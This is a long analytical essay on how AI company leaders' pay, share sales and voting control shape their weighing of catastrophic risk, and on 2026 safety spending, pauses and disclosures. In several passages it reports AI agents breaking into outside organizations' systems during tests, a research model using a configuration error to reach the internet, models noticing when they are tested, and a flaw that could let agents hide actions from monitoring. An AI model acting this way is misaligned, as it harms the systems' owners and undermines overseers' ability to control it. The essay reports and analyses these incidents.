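AI company leaders know about catastrophic risk in general, as BP's leaders knew about blowouts. But they may not hear about a worrying test result for a particular model, or may see it only as one line in a report full of good results. A leader who says publicly that the risk of catastrophe is 10% could still approve a dangerous release because nobody told her what the testers found.

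### The neglect that nobody investigates

Investigators studied these three cases because they ended in disaster, so the cases can't show how often other companies ignored similar warnings and had no disaster.

Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous sites, and the managers of 200 of them ignore a serious warning. Over ten years, 2% of those 200 sites have a disaster, compared with 0.25% of the other 800. That makes four disasters at sites where managers ignored a warning and two at the others. Although 196 of the 200 sites with an ignored warning have no disaster, someone who studied only the six disasters would find an ignored warning in four of them and might conclude that ignoring warnings usually ends badly.

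The same investigator couldn't tell how common neglect was. Six disasters would also be about what we'd expect if managers at 500 sites had ignored warnings and each site had a 1% risk. She would never see the false alarms, where managers spent heavily to protect against something that was never going to happen.

The 2011 earthquake and tsunami affected five nuclear plants on Japan's northeastern coast, and the National Academies examined why the damage differed. Neither the Onagawa plant nor the Tokai plant had a meltdown. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake's center than Fukushima Daiichi, but its owner had built it almost 15 meters above the sea. At Tokai, the operator had been raising the walls around its seawater pumps after the local government published a new tsunami estimate. The work was unfinished and one pump flooded, but the others kept running.

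So other Japanese companies took tsunamis more seriously than TEPCO did, although Onagawa's owner made its choice decades earlier. But five plants are a small sample, and all of them are on a coast where disaster struck.

Possible neglect occasionally comes to light without an accident. In September 2026, two top executives of another Japanese nuclear operator resigned in a scandal over tampering with earthquake data, according to Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026).

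## How AI company leaders are paid and who can overrule them

The founders of AI companies earn little from annual bonuses like the ones Boeing paid its executives. Most of their wealth is in shares they have held for years, so their time horizons depend mainly on when they can sell those shares, whether they choose to, and whether anyone can fire them.

Anthropic has disclosed the most about how its leaders are paid and who can overrule them. It published its S-1 on October 26, 2026, and its shares started trading on Nasdaq on November 19.

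### What the Amodeis earn

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, received most of their 2025 pay in stock and options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

| 2025 pay | Dario Amodei | Daniela Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $0.65 million | $0.65 million |
| Restricted stock units | $9.26 million | $9.26 million |
| Stock options | $4.03 million | $4.03 million |
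| Other, mostly security and a share buyback | $4.01 million | $2.46 million |
| Total | $17.96 million | $16.41 million |

A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share once its holder meets certain conditions. The 2025 units vest every quarter from February 2026, over about three years if the installments are equal. Neither those units nor the ones Anthropic gave the siblings in 2026 could vest until the paperwork took effect for the company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of stock to the public. At the IPO price of $83, each sibling's units from both years were together worth about $384 million.

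This condition shortened their time horizons for a while. If a safety problem had delayed the IPO in the autumn of 2026, it would also have delayed these shares. But each sibling already had about $20 billion in Anthropic stock, so the units probably didn't matter much.

Anthropic has grown so fast that their options work almost like shares. The 2026 options let them buy shares at $17.66, so the price would have to fall 79% from $83 before those options became worthless.

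None of the pay conditions Financial Express reports concerns safety. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* likewise reports that the performance condition on the 2026 awards was the IPO, and that Anthropic wants its pay to retain its leaders and align them with long-term shareholder value. Even if the pay does both, its leaders will have the company's break-even point rather than society's.

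Anthropic can also claw back pay after a financial restatement, a correction to accounts it has already published. An executive who hid a dangerous test result but kept honest accounts wouldn't trigger that rule. Executives also can't pledge their shares as security for loans or use financial contracts to protect themselves against a fall in the price. This probably does more to lengthen their time horizons, because they stay exposed to the share price until they sell.

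### When they can sell

Each of Anthropic's seven founders had between 241 and 245 million shares at the end of September 2026, including some options and stock units, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together they had about 1.7 billion, or roughly 9% of the company, counting all the shares it has promised to staff and investors.

Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold 3,378,378 shares in Anthropic's IPO for about $280 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that existing holders sold 23.65 million shares in total. That total is seven times what each Amodei sold, so the other five founders probably each sold the same number.

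Each Amodei sold about 1.4% of their stake. A sale like this makes a founder slightly less vulnerable to an accident that destroys the company but leaves her alive. For the founder with logarithmic utility in the earlier example, having $280 million outside the company instead of $100 million raises the break-even risk from 0.55% to about 0.68%.

The founders have agreed not to sell most of their remaining shares for up to a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. They can sell up to 29% after about six months and the rest after 365 days or once Anthropic reports its results for the third quarter of 2027, whichever comes first.

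A year is short compared with the ten years in the worked example. If a founder sold her shares as soon as these rules allowed, she would bear less than a tenth of the risk from a release made at the IPO. Her break-even probability would be about 35%, compared with 3% for the company. Selling that fast would probably hurt the share price badly, since investors would notice a founder selling $20 billion of stock. But after 2027, her horizon will depend much more on her own choices than on any rule.

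Other staff could sell sooner. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, exercised options on 830,000 shares at $1.30 each on November 27 and sold the shares for about $90 to $92 each, according to the SEC's *Form 4* (2026), a disclosure to the US securities regulator. He made about $74 million before tax and kept more than 12 million options with the same exercise price.

Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the day of the IPO and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, Mint reports. After that, most must schedule their sales in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. An employee subject to that wait who sees a worrying test result can't respond by selling the next day and leaving the buyer with the risk, though she might already have sold 45% of her shares.

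Selling shares also reduces how much an evaluator loses by raising the alarm. If she starts with $5 million in shares and sells 45% of them, a warning that halves the share price costs her about $1.4 million instead of $2.5 million. She also loses less if nobody speaks up and the company collapses.

Staff had sold shares before the IPO too. In 2025, Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares held by people who had worked there for at least two years, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

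Many of the remaining selling dates come soon after quarterly results. Up to 3 billion shares could become available after the results for the first quarter of 2027. Edmans and colleagues found that chief executives cut investment and released more good news in quarters when more of their stock vested. These dates are a chance to see whether Anthropic does something similar.

### A promise to give most of it away

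Anthropic's leaders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A pledge like this doesn't necessarily make money less important to them or make them more careful.

A founder who keeps her whole fortune gains little from extra money, but a charity might do almost as much good with its last $600 million as with its first. A founder who plans to give most of her fortune away may therefore value each extra dollar nearly as much as the one before, which moves her break-even probability toward the company's 3%. She could accept more risk than a founder who keeps the money, because she thinks of the lives her donations could save.

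But someone who gives away most of her fortune presumably cares about strangers, and strangers would suffer most of the harm from an accident. If she counted all of that harm, she would wait at any risk above 0.27%. The pledge is therefore better evidence about the founders' values than about their incentives. The timing of the gifts also matters, because a founder is financially exposed to the company until she gives her shares away.

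### The founders' votes and the trust

The founders own about 9% of Anthropic but control most of the votes on matters that go to all shareholders, because their company, Founder LLC, holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of those votes. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, and a majority usually decides, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Dario Amodei therefore can't control these votes alone.

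The Class F share's voting weight adjusts to stay at 50.1%, so issuing more stock doesn't weaken it. The founders could also sell most of their stock and still outvote everyone else, as long as at least three eligible founders remain. This protects their position for many years, but it doesn't give them a financial reason to care about what happens in those years.

The founders can't choose most of the board because Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". They include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, receives a fixed annual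 fee, according to Financial Express. The trustees therefore shouldn't profit from a rushed release.

The trustees can dismiss Amodei only through the directors they elect. That process could remove a leader who takes too much risk for years, but it's probably too slow to stop a particular release.

The trust's designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could check the trustees' actions, and that the required majority would grow over time. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees will vote through a special class of stock, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

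In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped reverse Altman's dismissal without a formal vote. TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported that year that Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, could imagine a similar crisis there. If one happened now, employees who sided with the founders would have votes and could also threaten to leave.

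The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board has two members, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL. Under the company's new policy, outside directors receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock. Adam Scholl's argument for paying safety evaluators in cash would also apply to these two directors, but a release that raised the share price by 3% would add only about $10,000 to the value of a year's stock. Narasimhan also chairs the compensation committee, so he is well placed to propose tying executives' pay to safety.

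### OpenAI

Altman told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. If this is still true, neither vesting nor option-like pay can explain his release decisions. In the worked example, he would gain nothing from the extra $30 billion and lose no shares in the accident. He would still have other reasons to hurry, such as keeping his job, beating rivals and raising money.

His colleagues do own shares. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a price that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. If OpenAI and Anthropic treat safety in much the same way, the chief executive's own shares probably don't matter much.

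The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a public mission, can appoint and remove OpenAI's directors. It also received about 26% of the shares when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Anthropic's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the foundation would lose a great deal of money if OpenAI's value fell. If it judged releases only by their effect on the value of its shares, it would have the same 3% break-even as any other shareholder.

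OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California is meant to prevent this by requiring its directors to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. This comes close to requiring the directors to use society's benchmark.

The agreement may change, however. OpenAI expects to list its shares eventually, though Altman has said it won't do so in 2026, according to Prothom Alo. One observer told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement, should the company's structure make it hard to list at a good price. Changing it to satisfy new investors would weaken its protection against investor pressure.

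### Musk's award for settling Mars

SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, went public in June 2026. It paid Musk only $54,080 in 2025, but it has promised him more shares with extra votes if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and the company puts 1 million people on Mars, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* (2026).

The award gives Musk a very long time horizon, since settling a million people on Mars would surely take decades. He would lose the award if an AI catastrophe destroyed SpaceX or killed everyone.

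But the award also works like an option, because Musk gets nothing from it if SpaceX grows steadily and misses the targets. Suppose a careful plan has a 10% chance of meeting both targets, while a faster plan has a 12% chance but also a 5% chance of destroying the company. The award alone gives him a reason to choose the faster plan. His existing shares give him a reason to choose the careful one, unless the extra speed raises their value by more than about 5%. He already owns a large part of SpaceX, so the shares may well matter more to him than the award.

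Neither target measures AI safety. Both apply to SpaceX as a whole, so fast growth at xAI could help Musk reach the $7.5 trillion target.

### Google and Meta

Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company, Alphabet, is a hired manager. His reported pay for 2025 was $10.9 million, most of it for security. Another official measure, which includes changes in the value of his unvested shares, came to $213.9 million. He therefore stood to gain or lose a lot of money as the share price moved, at least until those shares vested. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held just over half of Alphabet's votes, so they could protect him from impatient investors or replace him.

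At Meta, Zuckerberg is both chief executive and founder, and he has about 60% of the votes, according to Webull.

Google and Meta also have large businesses that they could lose in an AI accident. If the hypothetical company also owned a search engine worth $3,000 billion, an accident that destroyed the whole company would cost $4,000 billion. Releasing the model early would still bring in $30 billion, so the company's break-even probability would fall from 3% to 0.75%. That gives a large, diversified company a reason to be more careful than a start-up, though it might also expect to survive more accidents.

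| Company | What its leader has at stake | Who controls the votes | Likely effect on the leader's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $20 billion in shares for each founder | The founders on most shareholder matters; a trust elects most directors | Long if the founders keep their shares after 2027 |
| OpenAI | No shares, as Altman said in 2023 | The foundation appoints and removes directors | Depends on his job and the company's need for money |
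| SpaceX (xAI) | A large stake and an award for reaching very high targets | Mainly Musk | Very long, but the award encourages big risks |
| Google | Large unvested awards | Mainly Page and Brin | Depends on vesting and the founders' support |
| Meta | A founder's stake | Zuckerberg | Long if he keeps his shares |

### Does founder control make leaders more careful?

In 2003, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal found that executives seemed to worry more about losing their jobs than their bonuses. Founder control should ease that worry about jobs. Zuckerberg can miss a profit target without losing his, and Amodei most likely can too. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic has also warned investors that its public mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, which should make a costly delay easier to defend.

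A founder with secure voting control still has to pay the company's bills. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026 and raised another $91.6 billion in its IPO, so it doesn't need new investors soon. But it has also agreed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, or roughly $45 billion to $64 billion a year, and it can't cancel most of those deals, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. Anthropic has to keep growing to cover computing, staff and other expenses, and a long pause would make that harder. The founders' votes lengthen Anthropic's time horizon, but these contracts may shorten it by more.

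The main argument against founder control is that nobody can correct an overconfident founder. The Straits Times notes that Meta for years resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter. Zuckerberg could ignore those shareholders because he had most of the votes.

Ordinary shareholders would be a weak check on catastrophic risk, though, because in the worked example they break even at a 3% risk. If a founder believes the risk is 1% when it's really 5%, well-informed shareholders would want to stop her, so founder control removes a useful check. If the risk is really 1%, they would want her to release the model, and their votes would add to the pressure to do so. A company needs overseers who care about people outside it, such as Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation, to protect everyone else when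 the risk is between 0.27% and 3%.

Anthropic's seven founders might also correct one another. Suppose each has a 30% chance of badly underestimating a risk. If they made their mistakes independently, a majority would be wrong about 13% of the time. But some of them have known each other for more than a decade, they all left OpenAI to start the same company, and two are siblings. If they always thought alike, they would be wrong 30% of the time, like a single founder. They also vote together only on shareholder matters, so they wouldn't necessarily vote on a release.

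### What the filings leave out

A prospectus shows how many shares a founder has in the company, but not how much money she has elsewhere. A founder with billions elsewhere has much less to fear from the company's collapse.

Investors also can't judge what a safety committee can do from its membership alone. They would need to know whether Anthropic's committee sees test results before a release, whether it can stop a release, and whether it has ever tried. They would also need to know how much risk the company would accept, which they can't learn from pay tables and vote counts.

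Founders don't have to announce how long they will keep their shares. But Dario and Daniela Amodei, as senior executives and directors, have to report their trades within two business days. By the end of 2027, when the lock-up will have ended, investors will be able to see how much of their stock the Amodeis have kept.

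## What AI developers spent on safety and when they held back

How much leaders sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe is better evidence of the weight they give it than what they say in interviews. A leader who treats the risk as zero has no reason to give safety researchers computers that could train the next product, or to delay a release when no customer or regulator is complaining.

### Six percent of research computing

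In September 2026, Anthropic gave the clearest figure for the share of resources going to safety. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20 went to safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). That includes alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and safety testing. The share was 12% in research led by AI agents. Neither figure covers the computing power used to answer customers' questions.

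Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If 6% of that went to safety, it came to about $360 million in six months, a large sum even before salaries. The safety figure is rough, because internal use includes more than research and the week behind the 6% may not be typical.

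A share of 6% isn't necessarily too low. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a large model, and the right share depends on how much safer another dollar would make the models. At the same rate of spending, one more percentage point would cost about $120 million a year. In the worked example, that would be worth it to society if it reduced the chance of the catastrophe by about 1 in 90,000, and to the company if the reduction were about 1 in 8,000. Nobody knows whether the extra spending would achieve either. Its true cost would be higher than $120 million, because Anthropic has less computing power than its customers want and gives up sales when it uses more for research.

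The sample week ended before Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins on July 30, so the sample mostly shows what the company spent before responding to them. A second sample would show whether the share spent on safety has risen since. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated to slow down. If this means that Anthropic would spend more on safety once its rivals slowed too, then competition is holding its spending down, and a low estimate of the risk does not fully explain the current level.

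Outsiders have tried to measure safety work by counting publications. The blog analysis *how much of ai labs research is safety* found a "very robust downwards trend" in the share of Anthropic's publications that are about safety. It also notes that the company may be publishing more about its products, so the trend is weak evidence that safety research has shrunk.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The computer scientists Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the new "superalignment" team that would do the work.

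The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it didn't cover computing power that OpenAI acquired later. If the company's total grew tenfold, 20% of the old total would be 2% of the new one.

The team doesn't seem to have received even that. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

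Demand for ChatGPT was growing fast, so OpenAI gave up more with every chip the team used. High metal prices similarly made safety more expensive for mines. Refusing the team chips fits the short-horizon view, since the products would bring returns years before the research could. It also fits the view that others bear the loss. Leaders who thought the danger was negligible might also have refused the chips, but they would have had less reason to promise them, unless they did so to attract researchers.

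### Anthropic's changing pledges

In its first safety framework, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to withholding a model that was too dangerous until it had good enough protections. The company also promised to define each new level of safeguards before reaching the level below. In May 2025, it released Claude 4 Opus with its third level of protections but without the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed the system in October 2024.

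A more important change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. No visible incident preceded the decision, which is still in force. Anthropic lost nothing except some of its reputation, and it avoided a pause that could have been very expensive.

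The new condition depends on how close rivals are, not on how likely or how bad a catastrophe would be. That fits the argument that stopping alone achieves little because someone else will build the same thing. It fits less well with the view that leaders misjudge the probability of catastrophe, because a leader who thinks a dangerous model will never appear loses nothing by keeping such a pledge. She has a reason to weaken it only if she thinks it might one day make her stop.

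### Pauses after the summer's incidents

Both companies held back later that year.

| Decision in 2026 | How long it lasted | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training (August) | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic paused outside cyber tests and higher-risk training (August) | Several weeks | Its models broke into three organizations' systems |
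| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models (September) | 11 days | A research model reached the internet |
| OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Open-ended | The model did poorly in safety tests |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model (November) | At least six weeks | No specific incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the company announced the pause. OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company's expanded monitoring continues to add an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. OpenAI was responding both to the break-in and to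 early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident days later. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. Those engineers were about 3% of its staff. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of it was still on hold at the end of August, according to *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026).

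Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company says it had described both faults in earlier reports on its models, but it stopped this work only after they had contributed to real break-ins. Either the incidents showed that the faults were more dangerous than the company had thought, or its leaders responded less to a written warning than to an actual incident.

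Mills and Sabin (2026) point out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safety rules. The pause therefore reflects badly on Anthropic's forecasts. But it also shows that the company's leaders were willing to stop some work while rivals were close behind, six months after they gave themselves permission to keep going.

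OpenAI's second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. If each day cost as much as a day of the six-month delay in the worked example, the pause would have cost a $1,000 billion company about $1.8 billion. OpenAI could have lost much less if it made up the time later.

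### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The model had done poorly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI gave up the sales it expected from an October release, just after Anthropic had launched a strong new model, Opus 5.5.

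This is probably the best evidence that OpenAI's leaders respond to warnings. They acted on test results for a model the public had never used, although earlier incidents had surely made them more alert. They also acted while the company was reportedly looking for new investors, which is when, according to the short-horizon view, leaders would find a delay hardest to accept.

OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is weaker evidence that its leaders care about harm to strangers. Testers worried that the model would take actions nobody had authorized, and customers don't want that either, so a leader who cared only about OpenAI's profits might also have held it back.

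### Amodei's call and a six-week delay

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slower AI development. After a summer of break-ins by AI agents, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments then cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to bringing in the evaluators. According to Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, Amodei said his plan wouldn't sacrifice commercial advantage or America's lead in AI.

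Anthropic lost some political goodwill by making the call, since President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. But the call didn't slow the company down, and it released Opus 5.5 the same month. In November, the nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

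Anthropic slowed down on its own on November 30, when Amodei announced that it would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November. Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders.

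In the same essay, Amodei said Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models until it could improve the filters that catch misuse, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its controls. He called these delays "costly" but gave no figure. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using newly trained models for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

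At the worked example's rate, a six-week delay would cost a $1 trillion company about $7 billion. Shareholders would gain only if the delay cut the risk of an accident that destroyed the company by more than 0.7 percentage points, but society would gain if it cut that risk by more than 0.06 points. So Anthropic's leaders may think the risk is high, or they may be giving some weight to people outside the company.

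They may also expect the delay to cost much less, because staff can keep working on other models during it and some of the security work protects the company's secrets from theft. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. WPXI gives no reason for the rise, and other news could have caused it, but investors clearly didn't panic. Some may have expected a delay, since the October filing had disclosed that Anthropic had put off training a powerful model over security concerns (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026).

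The six-week delay is also short compared with the speed-up. A company that develops AI twice as fast as last year, but stops completely for six weeks, still makes as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old speed. Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". The delay still had weeks to run at the start of December.

### Experience, liability or new evidence

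The first three pauses followed incidents, and there are at least three possible explanations. Leaders may have needed to see a failure before they took the risk seriously, as people who learn about rare events from experience often do. They may have been afraid of lawsuits and regulators. Or they may have learned something new from the incidents, in which case they were right to change their plans.

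Altman's remarks support the explanation from experience. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* quotes him calling the Hugging Face attack "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally". OpenAI's staff had presumably written about such dangers for years, but their reports had not affected him as the attack did.

Fear of liability should make companies most careful where an outsider could sue, such as in tests that might reach another company's computers. Anthropic's August pause partly fits this, but its November delay doesn't fit well, because training a model inside a secure building has no obvious victim yet. OpenAI told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, which invites legal claims, although hiding the activity could have been worse for the company if it came out later.

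The honest-updating explanation also has some support. Until July, a developer could reasonably have doubted that its agents would break into a real company during a test. OpenAI also ended its September pause once it had fixed specific flaws, as we would expect if it was responding to information about its security.

The risk estimates that staff wrote before and after July would help to distinguish these explanations. If OpenAI's estimate rose from 0.2% to 0.4% and its leaders then spent ten times as much on prevention, they were probably responding more to fear than to new information about the risk. If the estimate hardly changed but the company's lawyers asked for a pause, concern about legal liability is the better explanation.

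Google's case may be another test of what prompts developers to act. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies in May, but it did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. If Google's staff knew in May and tightened their tests then, they were responding to the evidence, but if they knew and didn't tighten them until the newspaper called, they were more worried about publicity or lawsuits.

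Managers who saved extra cash after nearby hurricanes later returned to their usual cash levels, so how long the AI companies' caution lasts will also be evidence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet had a quiet year in which it might cut the extra monitoring.

### What Anthropic told investors

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October filing and 38 of the more than 250 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But many of those pages cover ordinary problems such as keeping staff, so the wording of the risk factors is more informative than their length.

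The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes a warning that very advanced AI systems "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if they are "not developed and deployed responsibly". Anthropic says it tries to reduce such risks but can give "no assurance" that it will succeed. The warning doesn't specify who might develop these systems irresponsibly, and a reader could easily assume that it refers to another company.

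Mowshowitz similarly complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. He is right about the sentence above, but Anthropic was more direct in places. In a draft that Reuters saw in September, the company said that its own work "could further increase the risk that our models cause harm". It also said that models may realize when they are being tested, which creates a "significant limitation" on checking their safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

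The filing often describes a danger to the public as a danger to the business. It warns that AI could develop too fast for adequate safety measures, which might lead to accidents, regulation or a damaged reputation and "adversely affect our business". A section on risk factors has to tell investors how they could lose money, so this wording doesn't prove that Anthropic's leaders ignore harm to everyone else. But an investor who relied on the filing would see the $1,000 billion in the worked example much more clearly than the $10,000 billion.

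Anthropic argues to investors that safety and profit go together. It says it believes that building trustworthy AI is a shared responsibility and "that the market will reward it", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. In a letter, the founders say they started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, and they present the share sale as a step toward that.

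Other parts of the draft make this harder to believe. Anthropic said that the returns on its safety spending were unclear and that safety work competes with model development for computing power, money and researchers. It also said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. If customers fully rewarded safety, Anthropic wouldn't have to choose between safety and model development so often. David Hsu, a business professor quoted by CBS News, said the company was asking investors to fund a race toward more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up.

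Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic would give up more for safety than the filing suggests. The six-week delay, which Amodei announced 11 days after the shares began trading, partly supports this. The delay also weakens his conclusion that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did, though six weeks is a small exception. Companies have good reasons to sound ordinary when they sell shares, so the filing is a poor guide to what Anthropic's leaders would do in an emergency.

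### Checking the companies' accounts

Most of this evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic chose the week it measured and decided what counted as safety work. OpenAI decided when its systems were secure enough to resume training. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several weaknesses in those systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.

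Anthropic gave METR unusual access, including internal data and interviews with its researchers, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It then removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. His second reason is fair, though it also serves Anthropic's interests.

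Computing power may be easier to check. Anthropic calls it one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they use their computing power and that independent auditors verify the figures. An auditor could then check Anthropic's 6% figure and see whether it rose after July. The auditor would still have to decide what counts as safety work, because a company could raise its share by relabeling existing work on product reliability.

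## What has made companies give rare disasters more weight

In March 1979, a reactor at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island plant partly melted down. The American nuclear industry set up a system of inspections afterward that is still running 47 years later, so it's a good test of whether caution can outlast the memory of an accident.

### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

In December 1979, the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects and grades their plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on more than 100 interviews to describe how bad safety practices were before the accident and how INPO helped change them. The title refers to the risk the companies shared that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

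The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It found that a team of about 20 people, some permanent staff and others on loan from other utilities, inspected each site every two years. They spent two weeks at the plant, where they also watched operators handle emergencies in a simulator.

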